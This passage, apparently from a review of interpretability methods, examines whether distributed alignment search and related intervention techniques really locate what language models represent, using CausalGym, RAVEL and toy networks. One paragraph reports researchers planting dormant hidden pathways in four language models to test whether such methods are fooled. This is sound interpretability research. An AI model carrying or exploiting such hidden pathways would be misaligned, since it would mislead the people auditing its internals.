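The exceptions also fit this explanation. In 28 combinations, a direction with an effect above T was available, but minimizing cross-entropy did not find one. In 27 of these, the base answer was "ever", which the models already gave a probability below 1 percent. Most of the available effect came from making "ever" even less likely, which hardly reduces cross-entropy.

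### Sites where the whole state has no effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz then compared the two kinds of swap at 18,221 sites in six smaller models, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of those sites, by a median of 0.14 T.

Swapping a site's whole state might have little effect alone but more when combined with a swap at another site. They therefore also measured how much the whole-state swap added to a swap at one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and used whichever of the two effects was larger on the training pairs as the reference. DAS still exceeded this stricter reference at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had a significant positive effect but the stricter reference did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

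One example uses the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", which Qwen2.5-0.5B has to summarize as "great" or "terrible". The source review has "vile" and "hated" in place of "sweet" and "cherished". At the verb in layer 10, whole-state patching had an effect of about 0.1 T, while the learned direction had an effect of 0.86 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base-run values, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 T. The hidden state at a word helps determine how strongly later positions attend to it, and the learned direction had made the last word attend more strongly to the verb. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58 percent of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90 percent of its effect.

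The choice of objective affected the result here too. Minimizing squared error against T still produced an excess, because most sites carry only part of T. When the target was the site's own whole-state effect, the learned effect stayed close to that target.

However, a direction can produce an effect larger than the network's own without being trained. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested two directions that can be computed without a search: the difference between the average states of the two classes, and the average gradient. On tasks other than indirect object identification, these produced 0.88 and 0.93 times the summed whole-state effect, but the direction halfway between them produced 2.11 times that effect. Such directions already exist in the network, and an objective that favours large effects selects them.

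The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network. It ranked sites by their excess only moderately well, and at 4,894 sites the DAS effect exceeded the maximum the theory predicted, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching does not depend on the theory, because both effects are measured directly.

### The CausalGym scores

The choice of objective also affects published rankings of methods. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 linguistic tasks, using Pythia models of nine sizes. The score took the average change in log odds at the most effective part of the sentence for each layer, then averaged these values over layers. In the largest model, DAS scored 9.95 and the next best method, a linear probe, scored 3.42. Arora and colleagues suspected that much of this lead arose because only DAS was trained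 on the model's outputs, since it also did well when they replaced the answers with arbitrary words.

CausalGym included whole-state patching as a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published DAS scores by the whole-state scores and found median ratios of 2.1 to 3.1, depending on model size. They also found that the released code swapped the word positions of base and source, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this and reran those tasks on the five smallest models, the median scores of the probes and the difference of means rose to between 0.96 and 1.00 times the whole-state score, while the DAS medians were between 1.9 and 3.7 times that score. The simpler methods therefore transferred about as much as the network itself does, and the size of DAS's lead is not evidence that it located the contents better.

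Whole-state patching supports some of CausalGym's conclusions. It showed the same path that Arora and colleagues had traced in Pythia-1B, which uses "No" at the start of a sentence to predict "any" later on. In their account, the information moves from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and then to the main verb. But DAS also had an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where patching the whole state had an effect of at most 0.06 T. A map of DAS effects alone would suggest that the network still relies on "No" in those layers.

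Curt Tigges and colleagues reported that one sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B had 109.8 percent of the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz got 114.7 percent with the same code, but their 95 percent band ran from 85.0 to 137.4, so the direction's effect may not be larger than the whole state's.

### Accuracy and the reporting check

IIA can hide an effect larger than the network's own because it counts only whether the answer matches the prediction. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the log odds of the source's answer are −2 in the base run. If whole-state patching adds 4, the log odds become 2, which is a probability of 88 percent. If swapping a learned direction adds 12, they become 10, which is a probability above 99.99 percent, but IIA counts each swap as one success.

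An excess shows up in IIA only where whole-state patching still fails on some pairs. At the readout, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 combinations with an excess. In 317 others, both were right on every pair. An excess might also partly explain why IIA in the Alpaca price experiment was higher than the model's own accuracy.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check to accompany any learned effect:

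1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, using the stricter reference, with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the surplus to the choice of direction and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole-state effect is not reliably above zero, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

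They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. The table applies the check to the movie review, with effects as multiples of T:

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
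| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I" (second clause), layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 0.006 |

The check is limited in tests of algorithms because whole-state patching is a suitable reference only if the predicted answer is the source's own answer. In the adding network from the Stanford AI Lab, with base (1, 3, 5) and source (4, 5, 6), swapping the intermediate sum should give 14, but swapping the whole state gives 15 because it also transfers the third number. The check therefore does not apply directly to most of the swaps in the hierarchical equality or month experiments. An experimenter could still use it on pairs that differ only in the content being tested. For example, with (4, 5, 5) as the source, the whole-state swap also gives 14.

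### Hidden states outside their normal range

An effect larger than the network's own is an excess in how far the output moves. Grant and colleagues instead measured how far altered hidden states are from natural ones, using the least total movement needed to turn one set of states into the other. This distance was larger than the distance between comparable sets of natural states for all three methods they tested: adding the difference between two class averages, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. They do not conclude that results from these methods are wrong.

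One of their examples shows how a harmful divergence can activate a unit that is normally inactive. Three ReLU units take a state of four numbers as input, and the network outputs "A" if any unit is active. Natural A states activate the first or second unit. The third computes the sum of the first two numbers minus the sum of the last two, which is never positive for a natural state. Adding the difference between the class averages to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay inactive, the third rises to 0.5, and the network outputs "A". The intervention appears to succeed, but no natural A state produces that output through the third unit.

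To reduce this divergence, Grant and colleagues add the penalty from their Alpaca price experiment to the training objective. For each swap, the experimenter averages natural states that already have the intended combination of contents, and penalises the distance between the swapped state and this average. In an artificial task with ten classes, they applied the penalty only within the learned subspaces and used it in place of the usual objective. The gap along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, IIA stayed above 99 percent, and the learned map worked better on classes from a different part of the space. They acknowledge that the method reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike and cannot guarantee the removal of every hidden pathway, so they also advise researchers to report the divergence and to test each intervention in different contexts, as *Reading the Gate, Not the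 Interference* (2026) does for merged models.

Later work suggests that distance from natural states is a poor warning sign. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which swaps depended on them. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did. DAS readily found the pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that drive some units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes in this task depended mainly on them. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent.

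Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in the unmodified models. At most 0.8 percent of successes with standard methods relied heavily on feed-forward units outside their normal range, though the share was about 30 percent for verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B when they barred DAS from the most obvious directions. The low share with standard methods is reassuring about silent feed-forward units, but the test did not cover attention, which carried much of the excess in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments. The test also missed almost all planted pathways in which each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

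### Real opposing components

A defender of DAS can reply that networks may contain components that really oppose each other. Suppose that h1 in the two-unit example carries "the subject is plural", and h2 carries another content that usually accompanies it and favours the singular verb. Patching along a direction that isolates h1 then has an effect of 3 because it changes the first content without changing the second. Whole-state patching changes both, so it understates the effect of the first.

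Tanyel and Ayvaz tested one version of this reply. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the base and source often differ in noun as well as grammatical number, as with "senators" and "minister", so the change of noun might have opposed the change of number. They built new pairs that changed only the number. The median effect of DAS was still 1.20 to 2.14 times T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 before, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the opposing component, but they note that the test cannot separate number from other features of the plural form.

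For sites where the whole state has no effect, they answer that the output receives only the net effect, so the network passes on little of what DAS isolates there. This is right for the inputs they tested, but two contents that cancel on those inputs could have separate effects on other inputs, so a missing net effect does not prove that the content is absent.

Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practice because it requires weights in matching proportions, though it could arise if the inputs vary in only a few ways. In their example, the output is h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4, and h1 always equals h2, so normally only h3 and h4 affect the output. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Swapping in the source's h2 alone also gives −1, even though h1 and h2 cancel in normal runs. Swapping in the whole state gives −1 as well, so the learned effect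 equals the whole-state effect and the reporting check would not detect the problem. The dormant-pathway direction in Makelov and colleagues' small network also has exactly the whole-state effect, but their residual-stream direction has a larger one, even though they identified the heads that write and read that information.

The size of an effect is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction is genuine, because a direction can encode the content even if patching it produces an excess, and can produce no excess even if the network doesn't normally use it. To show that there are two opposing contents, an experimenter needs inputs on which one changes without the other. If a source differs from the base only in the content of h1, patching the whole state also has an effect of 3, and the excess disappears. If h1 and h2 change together on every input, 3 and −2 are only one way of dividing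 a single change, and 1 and 0 describe the network's behaviour just as well. The only reason to count two contents would then be evidence that different components of the network write or read them.

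## Whether the tests can tell one content from several

If two contents change together on every input, a swap always changes both, so a successful swap cannot show which of them the network uses. This holds even when the swap's effect is no larger than the network's own.

### Inputs that always agree

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Hidden unit h1 copies x1, hidden unit h2 copies x2, and the output copies h1, so x2 never affects the output. An experimenter who has only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) proposes that h1 carries the value of x2.

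Every swap of h1 between these two inputs has the predicted effect, so IIA is 100 percent. On these inputs, the wrong algorithm (copy x2 to the output) is even an exact causal abstraction of the network. The error shows up only when the two inputs differ, as in the last two rows of the table:

| Base | Source | Output after swapping h1 | Predicted if h1 carries x1 | Predicted if h1 carries x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
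| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With all four inputs there are 16 combinations of base and source. The right hypothesis correctly predicts all 16 outputs, and the wrong one correctly predicts eight.

Even with the two original inputs, the test finds the right vehicle. Swapping h2 never changes the output, so h2 fails. But the test cannot determine what h1 is about. Adding the condition "x1 equals x2" to the hypothesis makes its predictions accurate, but the hypothesis still names the wrong input as the cause.

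Real tasks can have the same structure. In a quiz whose options are always labelled A to D in order, "the fourth option is right" and "the answer is D" are always true together. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses questions with arbitrary labels, so the position of the right option doesn't determine its letter. In one question, the options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is right. In another, they are labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is right. Swapping a subspace's value from the second question into the first should produce "A" if the subspace carries the position of the right option, and "D" if it carries the letter.

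Muratore and Mathis tested subspaces in layer 17 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. On 44 pairs for which the two hypotheses predict different answers, swapping the subspace found by DAS produced the answer predicted by the position hypothesis 77.3 percent of the time. It produced the source's letter 5.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than the unaltered model did by coincidence. The subspace therefore carries position and not the letter, but only for some questions. When the base question had digits as labels, the swap transferred the source's position in fewer than half of the pairs, although the model answers 95 percent of such questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis infer that the model does not rely on this subspace alone for questions with digits.

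### Several algorithms in several places

Sometimes no choice of inputs helps, because several algorithms fit a network on all of them. Suppose a network adds three numbers, i, j and k, by storing each in its own hidden unit and summing the units in a single step. It never adds two of the numbers before the third. An experimenter could nevertheless propose that it first computes i + j, or j + k, or i + k. The table tests all three proposals on the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), first by swapping two units and then by swapping the single direction halfway between them:

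| Sum supposedly computed first | Predicted output | Hidden state after swapping two units | Hidden state after swapping one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| i + j | 14 | (4, 5, 5) | (3.5, 5.5, 5) |
| j + k | 12 | (1, 5, 6) | (1, 4.5, 6.5) |
| i + k | 13 | (4, 3, 6) | (3, 3, 7) |

The numbers in each hidden state add up to the predicted output, and the same is true for any other base and source. Three algorithms therefore fit this small network perfectly, each in exactly two subspaces, for a total of six perfect results. All six are correct coarse descriptions of the network, but none is evidence that it computes a partial sum.

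An algorithm that keeps i, j and k separate also fits, and it predicts more because it covers swaps of a single unit, such as (4, 3, 5), which the algorithm with i + j does not cover. This is a reason to prefer the more detailed algorithm, but it does not come from the definition of causal abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

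Experimenters can also narrow the options by learning the algorithm from data instead of proposing one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing discovery method recovers a causal abstraction under a low-rank assumption, which suits systems where many low-level variables play similar roles. Experimenters who use the method on a trained network still have to check that the assumption holds there.

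### Differences between mappings that do not matter

Some of this multiplicity is harmless. Two searches may return the same plane with its axes turned differently, and it would be odd to count these as two contents. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which changes of description are harmless in this way. They consider a representation divided into blocks, groups of coordinates that each carry one high-level concept. Some learning methods provably recover each block as a whole but leave the coordinates inside it undetermined.

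Their theorem concerns recodings that keep every constructive abstraction built on a given set of blocks. These are exactly the recodings that change coordinates reversibly within each block and then, if desired, rearrange the coordinates. Any recoding that mixes blocks breaks at least one such abstraction. The theorem has several conditions:

- The detailed model and the high-level model are both deterministic.
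- The division into blocks is given, with one block for each concept.
- The high-level model is already an exact constructive abstraction of the detailed one.
- Each intervention sets one or more whole blocks to fixed values.
- When the representation changes, the record of which block belongs to which concept changes with it.

Their example of harmful mixing has two binary variables, x1 and x2, each in its own block. The recoding replaces x1 with y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 if they are equal, and keeps x2 as y2. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying y2 into y1 rather than fixing a variable at a value. Recovering x1 takes both y1 and y2, so x1 no longer has its own block. Much the same mixing of two variables occurs in the translation that found "the faces match" in a circuit that never compares the faces.

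The guarantee covers all abstractions on the blocks together, so a recoding that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose the blocks are {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}, and each concept records only whether the two values in its block differ. Flipping both x1 and x2 whenever x3 is 1 mixes the blocks, but it never changes whether x1 and x2 differ.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried moving interventions between separately trained networks. They trained eleven autoencoders (networks that encode an input as a few numbers and rebuild it from them) on artificial data with two known concepts. One served as the reference, and six of the other ten rebuilt their inputs too poorly to use. In the remaining four, edits carried over from the reference gave normalised errors of 0.009 to 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for rebuilding an unedited input. This is a favourable case, because the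 architecture matched the way the data had been generated and the researchers used labelled examples to pair blocks with concepts.

For the adding network, the theorem implies that rotating the axes within the plane of the first two units makes no important difference. The theorem takes the blocks, and therefore the number of distinct contents, as given, so it cannot show whether to group i with j or j with k.

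### Looking inside a content

In the adding network, the plane of the first two units passes the test for i + j, but it holds two numbers, i and j. An experimenter can discover this by testing for i within the plane, since swapping the first unit alone transfers i and leaves j in place.

Geiger and colleagues did the same when they searched the equality subspace for the first object. They froze the rotation that DAS had learned for the relation and trained a second rotation inside its subspace, to look for half of its dimensions that carried the identity of one of the two related items. They also applied this substructure test to entailment between words.

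The entailment experiment used a BERT model fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. If the sentences contain a negation, the direction of entailment reverses, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The model solved the task perfectly. DAS then found an apparently perfect match between the model and an algorithm with two intermediate variables, one for whether there is a negation and one for whether the first word entails the second.

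The table compares the two experiments. It gives IIA in the first layer of the equality network and in layer 9 of BERT, over the sizes of subspace that Geiger and colleagues tried:

| Content and place of the search | Equality network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The relation, in the whole layer | 0.85–0.99 | 1.00 |
| The identity of one item, in the whole layer | 0.49–0.52 | 0.93–0.96 |
| The identity of one item, inside the relation's subspace | 0.50–0.51 | 0.97–0.98 |

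In BERT, the supposed entailment variable split into two words, and Geiger and colleagues describe it as a "data structure" that holds both. As an invented example, let the base pair be "bird" and "animal" and the source pair "mallard" and "duck". The first word entails the second in both pairs, so swapping only the relation should leave the answer at "entails". Swapping only the second word gives "bird" and "duck", which should change the answer to "neutral" because a bird need not be a duck. A state that recorded only whether the entailment holds could not produce that change.

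The relation still passed the original test, because swapping both words also swaps every relation between them. The same subspace should therefore pass for "the first word is longer than the second" in a task that depended on word length, if the later layers could compute that relation. Passing the test for a relation shows only that the subspace contains enough information to determine it. To show that the relation is a content in its own right, the experimenter needs evidence that the state encodes the relation without encoding the items.

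The scores come from the training examples and are the best of three runs, so some overfitting is possible. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the IIA of 0.97 for the smallest subspace, because choosing 32 dimensions out of 64 involves only 1,024 free parameters and the search had 10,000 examples to fit. More surprisingly, the search inside the subspace did better than the search of the whole layer. The layer contains the subspace, so the wider search missed a better solution, and its scores of 0.93 to 0.96 were not the highest possible.

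A negative result from the substructure test can also depend on which subspace the first search returned. In the adding network, the single direction halfway between the first two units also passes as an encoding of i + j. Because this direction has only one dimension, a search inside it would never find i, even though the layer stores i in its own unit. The equality result avoids this problem because Geiger and colleagues also searched the whole layer for the first object and failed to find it there too.

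The test has no natural stopping point. The identity of a word might split into "is an animal" and "is a bird", and those might split again. Experimenters can test only the divisions that somebody has proposed. The claim that equality is a distinct content therefore means that it has not split into the objects, the components that the most obvious rival algorithm would use.

### Changing a city's country and nothing else

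A content can also fail to be distinct because it shares its vehicle with a related content. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring this. It covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude. The aim is to find a part of the hidden state that carries one of these attributes and none of the others.

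In a typical test, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the experimenter replaces the candidate subspace with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain "French". This yields two scores:

- The cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute to the source's value.
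- The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave an untargeted attribute at its original value, averaged over the other attributes.

The benchmark's overall score is the average of the two scores. The cause score is ordinary IIA for a question about the targeted attribute, so most of the tests described so far would measure only that.

Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama2-7B, using facts that the model knew. Ordinary DAS learns from the first kind of test. They also introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty during training whenever a swap disturbs another attribute. The table gives the results as percentages, for cities that the search had not used:

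| Attribute | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | Multi-task DAS: cause | Multi-task DAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Timezone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |

The subspace that DAS found for "country" changed the country 84 percent of the time, which would normally count as good evidence that it encodes the country. But it left the other attributes unchanged only 30 percent of the time, so it is closer to a subspace for "which city this is". With the penalty for changing other attributes, that figure rose to 83 percent, but the success rate for changing the country fell by 18 points. The tradeoff was worse for language when the test used new wordings instead of new cities. The other attributes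 stayed the same 90 percent of the time, but only 20 percent of the swaps changed the language.

The overall scores make the methods look better than they are, because a method that changed nothing would score about 50 percent, the average of almost perfect isolation and almost no causal effect. Across all five kinds of entity, multi-task DAS averaged 60.1 percent on new entities and 65.6 percent on new wordings. Sparse autoencoders averaged 48.6 and 46.8 percent, and swapping the whole hidden state averaged about 40 percent.

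Multi-task DAS could isolate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the cause is the model or the data rather than one method's objective. Attributes were also easier to separate in later layers. For "country", isolation rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16.

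The interference between country and language has two possible explanations. The subspace may carry both, or it may carry only the country, and later layers may derive the language from it. In the second case, even a clean change of country would also change the language and would count as a failure on RAVEL, but the language should be easy to change without affecting the country. Huang and colleagues found interference in both directions, which favours the first explanation.

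The choice of cities may also contribute, because country and language usually vary together, like the two inputs that always agree. Swaps between Paris and Geneva, which share a language but not a country, would help separate them, as would swaps between Geneva and Zurich, which share a country but not a language. But correlation probably isn't the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues chose latitude and longitude partly because they are less correlated than the other pairs they discuss, yet these were just as hard to separate. Latitude and longitude do share a form of answer, a number of degrees.

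### Later results on selectivity

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, included RAVEL's cities in a wider benchmark for interpretability methods, and Muratore and Mathis report its results together with a baseline that swaps a random subspace of the same size. Half of the questions ask about the attribute that the swap targets, and half about another attribute. The table gives accuracy at the best layer, in percent:

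| Attribute | Gemma-2-2B: DAS | Gemma-2-2B: random | Llama-3.1-8B: DAS | Llama-3.1-8B: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85 | 62 | 83 | 62 |
| Country | 67 | 51 | 64 | 51 |
| Language | 70 | 55 | 70 | 57 |

A random subspace scores this well because it barely changes the answers, and half of the answers should not change. Its score is highest for continent, presumably because two cities are often on the same continent. DAS scored 13 to 16 points higher than the random subspace for country and language, and more than 20 points higher for continent. Muratore and Mathis's method, which takes the expected answers from the model instead of using labelled ones, scored lower than DAS on all six combinations. They also warn that more than one subspace may pass.

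Sparse autoencoders have improved on this test. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for them, uses a version of RAVEL in which a swap should make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a cause score of 0.60 and an isolation score of 0.65 for a new kind of autoencoder, with a causal effect roughly double that of similar ones. An isolation score of 0.65 means that about a third of the swaps disturb an attribute that should have stayed the same, though the paper describes the separation between attributes as exceptionally clean. The average of the two scores is only about 12 points above the average from changing nothing.

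The experimenter partly chooses the balance between the cause and isolation scores. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which isolates the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, trains on five times as many examples about language as about the other attributes, so that the search puts more weight on causing the change. Huang and colleagues also found that larger subspaces generally had higher cause scores and lower isolation scores. A pair of scores is therefore one point on a trade-off curve, and two methods can be compared only if one does better on both scores or the experimenter has traced the curve for each.

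The results also depend on the position searched. Huang and colleagues looked only at the last word-piece of each city's name. *HyperDAS* (2025) points out that models do not always gather information about an entity there, and uses a second network to automate part of the search. If a model spreads an attribute over several positions, poor selectivity at one of them does not show that the model fails to separate that attribute from others.

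RAVEL at least checks whether an intervention on one attribute also changes related attributes, which most evaluations do not. Mueller, Lee and colleagues, in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, object that researchers typically judge features one at a time and assume that concepts vary independently. They propose evaluating several concepts together, such as the sentiment, topic, voice and tense of a sentence.

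### Separate activations and separate storage

Even a perfect isolation score would apply only to the hidden state. Huang and colleagues look for separable attributes partly because they take earlier work to suggest that language models "store knowledge modularly". But their swaps don't change the weights, and contents that separate cleanly in the hidden state can share the same weights.

A memory with two items is enough to show the difference. Each item has a key, which is the input that calls it up, and a value, which is what the memory should return:

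- Item one has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0).
- Item two has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 1).

To store an item, we multiply each number in its value by each number in its key and add the results to a table of weights. Item one adds the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and item two adds (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so the finished table has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). To retrieve an item, we multiply the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the key and add up the products for that row. The result is (1, 0.6) for item one and (0.6, 1) for item two. A later layer outputs "one" if the first number is larger and "two" if the second is larger.

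Swapping the retrieved states works perfectly. If we present the key for item two but replace the retrieved state with (1, 0.6), the answer is "one". It could hardly be otherwise, because the later layer receives nothing except the retrieved state. The weights tell a different story:

| Change to the weights | Rows | Returned for item one | Returned for item two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
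| Delete what item one contributed | (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Double the value of item one | (2, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0.6) | (1.2, 1) |

Deleting item one changes what the memory returns for item two from (0.6, 1) to (0, 1). The answer is still "two", so an experimenter who looked only at answers would miss the change. Doubling the value of item one instead changes the answer for item two to "one". Any change to the value of item one changes the output for item two by 0.6 times as much, where 0.6 is the dot product of the two keys (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8). The interference would disappear only if the keys were at right angles.

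Someone who knows both keys can erase item one without affecting item two. If we change the rows to (0, 0.75) and (0, 1.25), item one returns (0, 0) and item two still returns (0.6, 1). Ramsey, Stich and Garon allowed for this kind of covert scheme, in which each item can be erased alone although no weight belongs to it. In this sense the two items are stored separately, and the first deletion did not follow that separation.

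But the remedy stops working as the memory fills up. Suppose we add a third item with the key (0, 1). Every possible key is now a weighted sum of the keys for items two and three. Because retrieval is linear, any edit to the weights that preserves the outputs for those two items also preserves the output for item one, so no edit can change item one alone. Swapping the retrieved states would still work perfectly, as long as the later layer can distinguish the three states.

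Real networks are more complex. The feed-forward blocks of language models, which some researchers describe as key-value memories, contain non-linear units that can stay inactive for most inputs, so the blocks can keep more items apart than they have dimensions. Swapping hidden states cannot show whether they do this for a given fact. Ramsey and colleagues raised the same question with their example of Henry, who forgets where his car keys are and nothing else. Editing the weights, as in the experiments that changed where a model located the Eiffel Tower, comes closer to testing this. But such edits are evidence of separate storage only if the experimenter also checks the facts whose memory keys are most similar to the edited fact's key, where interference should be greatest.

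## Whether limits on the mapping and tests on new inputs exclude spurious contents

Researchers can try to exclude spurious contents by restricting the search to linear maps or by penalising complicated maps. They can also test a result on altered versions of the task or on systems whose workings they already know.

### Restricting the search to linear maps

The usual reason for allowing only linear maps is that most layers in a network begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs. A single unit can therefore pick out a content that lies along a direction, whereas a nonlinear code takes several steps to read. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) report a similar argument from the probing debate, that simple probes find easily accessible information, along with the reply that useful properties might be encoded non-linearly.

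In an early test case, the success of linear probes depended on which variable they were trained to read. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that linear probes were poor at reading the colour of the discs in Othello-GPT, while non-linear probes were good at it. A year later Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well if they were trained to read "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Both results can be true. If "mine" is 1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is 1 and white to move is −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is 1. No weighted sum of the two numbers has the same sign as their product in all four cases, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from a state that stores only ownership and turn. The model's code was linear, but the first probes were trained to read colour, which the model did not store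 in that form.

Small recurrent networks provide a clearer counterexample. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. The smallest networks marked each position with a different order of magnitude instead of a different direction. The researchers compared this code to an onion, because one has to remove the largest layer to read the next. Larger networks learned linear codes for the same task.

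A one-unit example shows why a linear swap fails on such a code. Let A be 1 and B be −1, and let the unit store the first symbol plus half of the second. The sequence AB gives 0.5, BA gives −0.5 and BB gives −1.5. The sign of the number gives the first symbol, and the sign of what remains after subtracting that symbol gives the second. Putting the first symbol of BA into AB should produce BB. A linear swap can only copy the whole number, so it gives −0.5, which is BA, and changes both symbols. Replacing the outer layer, by subtracting 1 for A and adding −1 for B, gives 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5, which is BB. The two symbols can therefore be changed separately, but DAS would not find them.

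Circular codes are a milder case. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), studied such codes for contents like the days of the week. A linear search can find them if the experimenter allows two dimensions. Suppose January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Replacing both of April's coordinates with July's gives July, but replacing only the first gives (−1, 1), which is outside the circle, at an angle halfway between the two months. A search limited to one direction could therefore miss the content. "Three months later" also has no fixed direction, because the step from January to April is (−1, 1) and the step from April to July is (−1, −1).

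Finding a curved shape in a network does not show that the network calculates with it. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found months arranged in a circle in Llama, but the model first worked out the answer as an ordinary sum. Even so, Sutter and colleagues wrote in *Parasite Features* in late 2026 that growing evidence for non-linear encoding justified using non-linear maps.

Restricting the mapping to linear maps is therefore useful, but it does not define what a network can encode. The restriction excludes maps that amount to a table of the right answers, and in the distributive law experiment it separated the algorithm the researchers had built in from its rival. But it fails to exclude parasite features, and it wrongly excludes onion codes. The onion codes found so far come from small networks trained on an artificial task, so they are little evidence of how often large language models use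 anything similar.

### Control tasks

Another approach is to measure how much a search could have achieved without any help from the content. Hewitt and Liang did this for probes with what they called a control task. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random. A word kept its tag wherever it occurred, so a probe could learn the task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

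| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags equally well, but the large non-linear one could learn almost any set of tags. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may exist only because words are easier to identify there.

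Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to interventions in CausalGym. They trained each method to produce arbitrary words in place of the right answers, and adjusted its score for its success at doing so. The table compares DAS with linear probes in four of the nine Pythia models:

| Model | DAS, raw | Probe, raw | DAS, adjusted | Probe, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
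| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
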